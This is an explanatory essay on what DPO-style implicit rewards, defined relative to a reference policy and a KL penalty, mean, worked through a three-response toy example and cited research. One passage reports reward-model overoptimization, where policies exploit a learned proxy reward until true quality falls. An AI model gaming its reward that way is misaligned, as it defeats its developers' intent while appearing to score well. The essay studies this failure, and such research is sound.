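# What a Reward Learned Relative to a Reference Policy Means

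## Rewards, reference policies and the KL penalty

An implicit reward is a score for a language model's response, computed from two versions of the model, one from before some stage of training and one from after it. The score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the later version divided by its probability under the earlier one. It is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if training made it less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed why this score can be considered a reward. A common kind of training rewards a model for good responses and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. If such training fully succeeds, the score equals the reward used in training, apart from an amount that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The score therefore measures change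 from one particular model, and it is not obvious what it means away from that model.

### Policies, rewards and references

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards, call a rule for assigning these probabilities a policy. The notation π(y|x) stands for the probability that policy π gives to response y after prompt x.

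A reward r(x, y) is a number that rates response y to prompt x. It may come from a model of what people prefer, or from an automatic check such as a set of tests for a program. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the training objective is the same in both cases.

Training starts from a base model, which has already learned to write from a large body of text and often to follow instructions. The training penalises departures from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the instruction-tuned model as the most common choice and an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself as an alternative. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses whichever copy of the model generated the training data, because in large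 systems the machines that write responses can be several updates behind the machine that learns from them. A log-ratio against such a copy measures the change over only the last few updates, rather than over the whole of training as a log-ratio against the base model would.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy has moved from another. For one prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

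where the sum runs over all possible responses and log is the natural logarithm. In words: draw responses from the trained policy, and average the log of how much likelier each one has become. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Because the average runs over the trained policy's own responses, the divergence is large when that policy often produces something the reference almost never produced. A response that the trained policy has stopped producing adds nothing to the sum.

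The objective puts the reward and the divergence together:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by a positive number β. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising expected reward alone has a degenerate optimum: the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among ties. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty is also needed because, in practice, the reward is imperfect. As Rafailov and colleagues note, a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)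 describes the penalty as discouraging the policy from raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference. When such controls fail, according to Lambert, models repeat themselves, switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers.

### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: A is helpful, B is evasive and C is harmful. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The reward is ln 2, about 0.693, for A and 0 for B and C. Let β = 1.

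Even here, the KL penalty affects which policy is best. A policy that always answered with A would earn a reward of 0.693, but subtracting its KL penalty of ln(1/0.6), or 0.511, leaves 0.182. The reference policy scores higher because its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416 and its KL penalty is zero. The best policy lies between the two.

### Solving for the best policy

To find it, fix the prompt, drop x from the notation for a moment, and put both parts of the objective under one sum:

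J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a policy. Call its sum Z:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

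Dividing by Z gives a proper policy,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and in terms of π* the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second term is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its value is β log Z(x).

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) sets out this short form of the argument and its assumptions. The reference and candidate policies must give nonzero probability to the same responses, and Z must be finite. The argument also assumes that π can be any distribution, although a real network can't represent every distribution.

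*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint (here, that probabilities sum to one). The derivation shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

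In the example, exp(r/β) is 2 for A and 1 for B and C. The three products are therefore 1.2, 0.399 and 0.001, and Z is their sum, 1.6.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Trained policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (helpful) | 0.6 | 0.693 | 1.2 | 0.75 | +0.223 |
| B (evasive) | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.249375 | −0.470 |
| C (harmful) | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000625 | −0.470 |

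The trained policy has an expected reward of 0.520 and a KL penalty of 0.050, for a net of 0.470. This matches the formula's value, ln 1.6, and is higher than the net for either policy tried above. The outcome depends heavily on β. The probability of A would rise above 0.999 with β = 0.1 but reach only 0.617 with β = 10.

### Reading the reward back out

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

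r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The left side is the reward used in training. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which depends only on the two models' probabilities for one response. The last term is a prompt constant, which is the same for every response to a given prompt and so does not affect choices among them. In the example, the constant is 0.470, and adding it to the log-ratios in the table recovers the training rewards of 0.693, 0 and 0.

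For a real model, Z can't be computed in practice because it sums over every text the model could write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. But Z cancels out of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 0.693, which equals the difference between their rewards.

B and C have the same implicit reward, although the trained policy produces B about a quarter of the time and C about once in 1,600 responses. Training multiplied both probabilities by 0.625, so B is still 399 times as likely as C, as it was before training. The log-ratio depends only on that multiplier, not on each response's starting probability. C is rarer than B entirely because of the reference policy. The implicit reward alone therefore penalizes the harmful response no more than the evasive one.

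Real training only approximates π*. The usual algorithms optimise surrogate objectives, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges, so a model's implicit reward may differ from the reward its developers used. But as Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, any fine-tuned model is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, r = β log(π/π_ref). Substituting this r into the formula for π* cancels π_ref and leaves π, with Z = 1.

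The identity holds however the second model was made. Mitchell and colleagues computed implicit rewards for Vicuna, which its developers had fine-tuned, without using a reward, on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. So an implicit reward is no evidence that a model was trained to maximise a reward. Yamashita and colleagues add that during training the implicit reward changes with every update to the policy, so the identity does not show that the training is maximising a fixed score.

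### Learning from comparisons and learning from behaviour

One way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two responses they prefer. The usual link between their answers and a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters. With the rewards in the example, people would choose A over B two times in three, and they would split evenly between B and C. The example's reward describes labellers who are indifferent between evasion and harm.

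There are two common ways to fit the Bradley–Terry model to a set of comparisons. Developers can train an explicit reward model, which Lambert describes as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. They adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, and then train a policy against its scores under the KL penalty. Direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate network. It substitutes the inverted formula for r into the Bradley–Terry model, where β log Z(x) cancels:

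P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

The policy can then learn from the comparisons directly, and the reward exists only as a ratio between two models.

The comparisons can come from sources other than people, such as automated tests. Yamashita and colleagues rank one program above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, and they fit log-ratio scores to those rankings. The result has the same mathematical form as a reward learned from human preferences, but it reflects test performance.

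The other way to learn a reward is inverse reinforcement learning, which requires no comparisons. It infers the reward from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent is pursuing that reward. If the agent's policy is optimal under a KL penalty, an observer who knows the reference policy and β can infer the reward directly from the inverted formula. Without β, the scale of the reward is unknown, because doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

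Inferring a reward from comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose, while inferring it from behaviour requires one about what the agent is optimising. Someone collecting comparisons can also show C to labellers as often as they like, whereas someone sampling from the trained policy would see C about six times in ten thousand responses. Direct preference optimization trains on comparisons, but anyone who later examines the finished model has only the probabilities from the trained and reference policies, and must recover the reward from behaviour.

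The quantity β log(π/π_ref) could be interpreted in three ways. It could be a reward, determined up to a constant that depends on the prompt, with the reference policy only a means of expressing it. It could be an update, as Korbak and colleagues suggest when they treat the reference as a Bayesian prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and the trained policy as the posterior. It would then measure how the evidence changed that particular prior. Or it could be a step-by-step description of a policy. This fits the derivation in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), where β times the log-ratio at each step equals the advantage of the action taken, which is the value of that action minus the value of the state it was taken in.

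## First reading: the reward is independent of the reference

A labeller comparing two responses sees two pieces of text and picks one. The labeller does not know how likely the reference policy was to write either of them, and the Bradley–Terry model has no term for it. If that model is correct, taking the log of the odds gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log [P(y₁ preferred to y₂) / P(y₂ preferred to y₁)].

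The right side depends only on people's choices, so enough comparisons determine the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt. Labellers don't have to compare every pair, because the differences add. In the three-response example, odds of two to one for A over B give a difference of ln 2, and even odds between B and C give a difference of 0, so the difference between A and C is ln 2. A developer who started from another base model and asked the same people would find the same differences. On this view, π_ref appears in β log(π/π_ref) only because training built it into π, and dividing by it removes it.

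### The penalty as a guard

Early work on training language models from human comparisons treated the reward as independent of the reference policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text and fitted a reward model to the choices. They added the KL penalty only when they trained the policy, partly to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave the same reason for using the penalty when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and added that it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a short online summary of that work, reports that when the penalty's weight was very low, the model overfitted the reward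 model and began to produce bad summaries.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this kind of failure. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. Whatever the size of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the training early would have done.

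This result is good evidence for the first reading, though the experimenters warn that it may be sensitive to training settings. If early stopping can replace the penalty, the penalty looks like part of the training procedure rather than part of what people want. The result also makes the penalty look less useful as a safeguard, since it did no better than early stopping.

Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty for a purpose that fits this reading badly. In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive in sentiment, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. They called the penalty part of the definition of the task. In one experiment the reward was the output of a sentiment classifier, so they knew it exactly, but they still expected incoherent text without the penalty. The penalty therefore supplied something the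 reward left out, rather than making up for errors in estimating the reward. This is closer to the account of Korbak and colleagues, in which the reference is a prior.

A defender of the first reading can reply that the labellers answered too narrow a question. If they had also judged coherence, the comparisons would have reflected it. I think this reply is right up to a point, but it also means conceding that a reward fitted to narrow comparisons may be unusable without the reference it was paired with.

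### The equivalence class and the member that DPO selects

Rafailov and colleagues made the claim of independence precise. They call two rewards equivalent if

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. In other words, equivalent rewards differ by a prompt constant. Two lemmas show why the difference is harmless.

By Lemma 1, equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the proof takes one line because f(x) cancels from r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂). The lemma also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses. There, exp f(x) cancels because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction.

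Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty (Lemma 2). Replacing r with r′ multiplies π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. It also multiplies Z(x), the sum of these terms over all responses, by the same factor, so the factor cancels and π* does not change.

If β is positive and the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, then by Theorem 1 every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives such a reward. By the inverted formula, the result equals β log(π*/π_ref), and it is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

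Each class has only one such member. If there were two, with policies π and π′, they would differ by some f(x), so that π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to one over all responses, which forces exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and therefore f(x) = 0. The unique member is the reward that satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1,

that is, the one whose partition function Z is 1.

The definition of the class does not involve a reference policy, but the condition that picks out the member does. In the example, with the rewards kept at 0.693, 0 and 0 and β at 1, Z is 1.6 for the original reference and 1.2 for a second one that often produces C.

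| Response | Original reference | Implicit reward | Second reference | Implicit reward | Policy trained from second reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (helpful) | 0.6 | +0.223 | 0.2 | +0.511 | 0.333 |
| B (evasive) | 0.399 | −0.470 | 0.3 | −0.182 | 0.250 |
| C (harmful) | 0.001 | −0.470 | 0.5 | −0.182 | 0.417 |

Every implicit reward changes, but A stays 0.693 above B and C. The level of these rewards carries no information about people's preferences. It also depends on β. With the original reference and β = 10, A's implicit reward would be 0.272. So a response with an implicit reward of +0.5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with +0.2 on another.

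Developers of explicit reward models also set the reward's level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Gao and colleagues did the same for the initial policy's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the variance as well as the mean. Rescaling a reward, unlike shifting it, changes the optimal policy unless β is rescaled too.

The trained policy's behaviour depends on the reference even if the reward does not. In the last column, the policy still produces C more often than A because the second reference did. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that this can happen even when the implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

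### Responses that nobody compares

The argument so far assumes that people compare all the responses that matter. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, developers draw both responses in each pair from the reference policy. With the original reference, C would appear in about 20 of every 10,000 comparisons, 12 times against A and 8 times against B. From 10,000 comparisons, the estimated gap between A and B would have a standard error of about 0.03. The standard error for C's reward relative to the others would be about 0.46, two-thirds of the gap between A and C. The reference does not change C's reward, but it greatly affects how precisely developers can estimate it.

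Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this worry into a condition on the data called global coverage. It requires a number K such that no policy under consideration makes any response more than K times as likely as the reference does. It holds if the reference gives every response a probability of at least 1/K. Under this condition, the policy from direct preference optimization (DPO) falls short of the best achievable objective by an amount of order K√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on responses drawn from the reference. K is 1,000 in the example, but for responses hundreds of tokens long it would be so large that the guarantee would be of little use.

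They also proved that DPO can fail without global coverage. A version of their construction fits the example. Suppose the reference never produces C and gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so that the optimal policy gives them 0.75 and 0.25. A policy that gives A 0.679, B 0.226 and C 0.095 has implicit rewards for A and B that are both too low by 0.1. The difference between them is exactly right, so no comparison of A with B could reveal the error. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because it sometimes produces C and the reference never does.

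Song and colleagues address this by using an explicit reward model with bounded scores and computing the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates. If the scores never exceed R in absolute value, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, so coverage matters only for policies within that distance. They also added such a penalty to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries rose from 44% to 50.5%. This approach keeps the policy away from C but does not reveal C's reward.

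The more direct remedy is to show people other responses. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and human writers. Ziegler and colleagues gathered new comparisons as the policy changed. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs, though on the style tasks the new comparisons made little difference. Coverage then depends on how the data is collected, so a developer can improve it without changing how the reward is defined.

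No one can collect comparisons of every possible text, though, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) doubts that a dataset fixed in advance can cover enough for the most capable models. Training has to generalise to the texts the dataset leaves out. Song and colleagues give a small example where this can work, with three responses whose features always put the second's reward midway between the other two. If people prefer the second to the first, the third must be better still, provided the assumed pattern holds, and DPO can raise its probability without any comparison that includes it.

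### Unanimous preferences

Another difficulty arises when people always choose y over y′, because the Bradley–Terry model then fits their choices only with an infinite gap in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty that was supposed to guard against errors in the reward has no effect.

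Small samples can produce the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and the best-fitting reward gap will then be infinite. Gao and colleagues' gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so its choices showed which of two responses scored higher but not by how much. The researchers had to use a separate set of graded labels to set the scale of their reward models.

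Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that explicit reward models suffer less from this because developers regularise them and they underfit, which keeps their scores finite. DPO doesn't train an explicit reward model, so it loses this protection. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability. A response's reward becomes the probability that people prefer it to one drawn from a comparison policy μ. This reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty remains effective.

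This fix makes the reward depend on μ. Two responses would have almost the same reward if μ mostly produced responses that people nearly always preferred to both, and a larger gap if μ's responses were more evenly matched with the two. When μ is the reference policy, as it often is, the reward depends on the reference, which contradicts the first reading.

### Preferences that no reward can fit

The Bradley–Terry model may simply be wrong. Wills and colleagues study this case through a condition on triples of responses. Write f(y₁, y₂) for the log-odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂. If the log-odds are differences in reward, then

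f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0

for every triple, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They prove that the converse holds too, so a reward exists exactly when all these sums are zero. Their measure of failure, the triangle-curl, is the average square of the sum.

Preferences can break the condition without being circular. Suppose people still choose A over B two times in three and split evenly between B and C, but choose A over C nine times in ten. The sum is 0.693 + 0 − 2.197, or about −1.5, so no reward reproduces these choices. Wills and colleagues prove, under some boundedness assumptions, that at any model size the loss in predictive accuracy is at least proportional to the triangle-curl.

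A fitted reward must then be a compromise that depends on which pairs people saw most often. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the best-fitting reward puts A 1.12 above B and B 0.35 above C. With pairs drawn from the original reference, comparisons of A and B far outnumber the rest, and the gaps are 0.69 and 0.66, even though the people and their preferences are the same. I think this is the most damaging objection to the first reading, because it applies to explicit reward models as much as to DPO, and unlimited data does not remove it. The best available reply is that a developer can choose the mix of pairs, in which case the reward depends on that choice and need not depend on the reference.

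### Policies that cannot express the reward

Theorem 1, like the formula for π*, allows π to be any distribution, but a real network can express only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the expressible reward whose predicted preferences best match the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often.

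In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO matches people's preference for the first when βθ is close to 1, so with β = 10 it sets θ to about 0.1. The probability of the best response drops from 33% to 30%, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97. Training against an accurate explicit reward would have lowered θ to about −0.05.

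The data here is sound. The Bradley–Terry model is correct, the comparisons are unlimited, and the reference covers every response equally. If most comparisons had been between the first two responses instead, DPO would have set θ to about −0.05 and improved the policy.

In this case, the true reward still exists and is still independent of the reference, but it can't be recovered from the trained model. An explicit reward model may do better, since a reward can be simple even when the policy that optimises it is complicated. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes two cases. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, DPO and two-stage training both reach the optimal policy if their models are rich enough. But the reward model may be able to represent the reward even when the policy class does not contain the optimal policy.

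Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The corrections are limited to changes in reward that would not alter the direction of training at the reference policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. It answered 39% correctly with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO, compared with 25% before training. AuxDPO fits the comparisons using the log-ratio plus the correction, so computing only the log-ratio from the finished model would miss part of the reward.

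Their analysis also qualifies Lemma 2. When the policy class is limited and β is large, many rewards that differ by more than a prompt constant still lead to the same trained policy. In the one-parameter example, only the gap between the first two responses' rewards affects the result, because the reference gives those responses equal probability. If it favoured one of them, the third response's reward would matter too. For a limited policy class, the reference therefore affects which rewards are equivalent for training, but not which rewards people's comparisons can tell apart.

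## Second reading: the reward is a change applied to the reference

The second reading starts from the trained model rather than from the labellers. The model's behaviour depends on both the reference policy and the reward, whereas people's comparisons of two texts do not involve the reference. On this reading, the reward describes how to turn the reference's distribution over responses into the trained model's.

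### Prior, evidence and posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the best policy as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the trained policy as the posterior. Bayes' rule takes the prior probability of each possibility, before the evidence comes in, and multiplies it by a likelihood, which measures how well that possibility fits the evidence. It then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the likelihood is exp(r/β).

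They define the evidence as a "yes" from a yes-or-no variable that stands for optimality, and set the probability of "yes" for a text y to exp(r(y)), with β = 1. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the reward cannot be positive. For example, if r(y) is the log of the probability that y is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

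The three-response example fits this scheme once ln 2 is subtracted from every reward, which changes no choice. The rewards become 0 for A and −0.693 for B and C, so the likelihoods are 1, ½ and ½. A filter could draw responses from the reference, accept every A, and accept each B or C with probability ½. It would accept 80% of the draws, and 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the accepted responses would be A. The shares of all three responses would exactly match the trained policy. Korbak and colleagues regard filtering and KL-penalised training as two ways of approximating one posterior. Filtering draws samples from the posterior, while training adjusts a network until its distribution is close to it. A developer can therefore define the wrong posterior or approximate the right one badly.

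Bayes' rule depends only on ratios of likelihoods, so a reward that is the same for every response provides no evidence and leaves the model unchanged, whether its value is 0 or 100. Whether training made a single response more or less likely depends on the sign of its implicit reward, which is zero when the probability is unchanged. In the example, an implicit reward of zero corresponds to a training reward of 0.470, so B, with a training reward of 0, became less likely.

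An implicit reward of zero means that training left a response's probability unchanged, whether the response is good or bad. An excellent answer that the reference already gave would have a reward of zero if training made it neither more nor less likely. So would a string of nonsense that was equally unlikely before and after training.

### Removing the penalty

Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, lowering β amounts to counting the same evidence more times. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the likelihood ratio in favour of A from 2 to 1,024. With no penalty, the prior has no effect and only A is left. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it.

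Even if A is best, a full distribution is useful because it also shows how uncertain a model is, and a model's single most probable output is often of poor quality. They grant that there is some case for giving A every time in tasks such as translation, where people mostly want one good output.

They go on to argue that reward maximisation is not what makes KL-penalised training work. Training degenerates without the divergence term, while generative distributional control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence from a target distribution. This argument may be weaker than they intend, because a prior is not the only protection against collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to maximising expected reward, but prevents it by dividing each outcome's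 reward by the outcome's current probability. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, with no penalty needed. A prior does add a particular kind of variety, in which ordinary text stays more common than strange text that earns the same reward.

Nor does the penalty guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the odds between two responses under the best policy:

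log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

Suppose the reference gives two responses the same probability and β is 0.001, a value they describe as common. A reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, as they usually are for two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the odds stay the same as under the reference, whatever β is. When the responses differ in both reward and reference probability, which one is more likely can depend on β. In one of their simulations, the reference favoured a response with a reward of 0.75 over one with a reward of 1, and the higher-reward response became more likely only when β fell below about 0.13. In all these cases, a narrow policy is the correct posterior when the evidence is strong or the prior is lopsided.

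The approximation can also fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with bigram policies, where each token depends only on the previous one. For all eight random base models, KL-penalised training pushed the share of valid outputs towards 1, but the variety of outputs collapsed and the policy moved away from the target distribution. Another bigram policy came much closer to the target, although only 43% of its outputs were valid. When a policy has collapsed in this way, its log-ratio reflects the failure of the approximation as well as the evidence.

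*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the Bayesian result holds when developers stop training early instead of penalising divergence, though it treats results about the limit of training as only suggestive anyway.

Korbak and colleagues also note that their account does not yet explain why, in other researchers' experiments, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for π* gives this relation for small updates. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference, then when β is large, the expected reward rises by about σ²/β and the divergence by about σ²/(2β²), so the gain is about σ√(2 KL). For the example with β = 1, this predicts a gain of 0.107, and the true gain is 0.104. But the calculation compares the best policies for different values of β, whereas the experiments followed policies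 through a training run, so it is at most part of an explanation.

### Moving preferences between reward and reference

A posterior does not reveal how much of it came from the prior. Let g(x, y) be any function of the prompt and response, and use it to define a new reference:

π_g(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(−g(x, y)/β) / N(x), where N(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(−g(x, y)/β).

N(x) must be finite. Now add g to the reward, so that the new reference favours a response less wherever the new reward favours it more. The product that determines the best policy becomes

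π_g(y|x) exp([r(x, y) + g(x, y)]/β) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / N(x).

N(x) is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The reference π_ref with reward r therefore has the same best policy as π_g with reward r + g, which is the exchange identity.

The equivalence goes beyond the best policy. Substituting π_g into the training objective gives, for every policy π,

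E[r + g] − β KL(π ‖ π_g) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log N(x).

The two objectives differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt, so they rank all policies in the same order. The identity therefore holds even if the network cannot represent π* or training stops before reaching it.

One useful choice is g = β log π_ref, which makes the new reference uniform over a finite set of responses. In the example, the trained policy does not change, but each response now has a reference probability of one third.

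| Response | Trained policy | Original reference | Implicit reward | Uniform reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (helpful) | 0.75 | 0.6 | +0.223 | 0.333 | +0.811 |
| B (evasive) | 0.249375 | 0.399 | −0.470 | 0.333 | −0.290 |
| C (harmful) | 0.000625 | 0.001 | −0.470 | 0.333 | −6.279 |

Relative to the original reference, A's reward is 0.693 higher than both B's and C's. Relative to the uniform one, it is about 1.10 higher than B's and about 7.09 higher than C's. The reward now implies a strong aversion to C, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Of the 7.09, 0.693 comes from the original reward and ln(0.6/0.001), or 6.397, comes from the original reference.

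In the previous section's table, the reward stayed fixed while the reference changed and the policy was retrained, so the gaps between rewards stayed at 0.693. Here the policy is fixed, so any preference removed from the reference must be added to the reward. The exchange identity does not refute the first reading, because labellers who split evenly between B and C would rule out a reward that differs by nearly 6 between the two. Someone who has only the trained policy lacks such evidence, but training the same agent from several references could provide some.

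At the other extreme, setting g = −r makes the new reward zero everywhere and the new reference equal to the trained policy. The same behaviour can therefore be described as the pursuit of a detailed reward from a blank starting point, or as a detailed default with no reward to pursue.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, simplifies by assuming a uniform prior over actions, and notes that this loses no generality because the reward can absorb any other prior. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes the same step as a lemma, which states that the negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, plus the average log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's responses. A KL penalty therefore adds an entropy bonus and a second reward, β log π_ref, which is higher for text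 to which the reference assigns higher probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the exchange to make good responses equally likely, even when their probabilities under the reference differ. Their method picks out the responses that score above a threshold and takes the one most likely under the reference, z, as an anchor. It then gives every other response y in that group the reward r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)], where the added term cancels the difference in reference probability. If both A and B counted as good in the example, B's reward would rise from 0 to 1.10 to offset its lower probability under the reference, and the best policy would produce the two equally often.

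### Defaults in control theory and bounded rationality

The idea of making a default distribution part of a decision problem is older than its use with language models. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, studied systems that move between states, such as a car on a hill. The system has passive dynamics, which are the probabilities of its next state when nobody controls it. A controller may replace them with any other probabilities, and it pays

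q(x) + KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x, p is the passive dynamics and u is what the controller puts in their place. This form turns the equation for the best actions, which is normally hard to solve, into a linear one, so these are called linearly solvable problems.

Todorov's simplest case is a fair coin for which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time costs ln 2, or 0.693, all from the divergence term. The best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.380. Distribution collapse occurs here too if the divergence term is removed, because the controller would then force the lowest-cost state, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) notes.

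In this theory, the default is the environment's passive dynamics. The controller cannot assign probability to a transition that the passive dynamics rule out, so it cannot jump straight to the goal or do what is physically impossible. *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) separates the two terms, with the state cost specifying the objective and the divergence serving as the control cost. Todorov could infer the state cost q from an optimal controller's behaviour because the passive dynamics were known independently.

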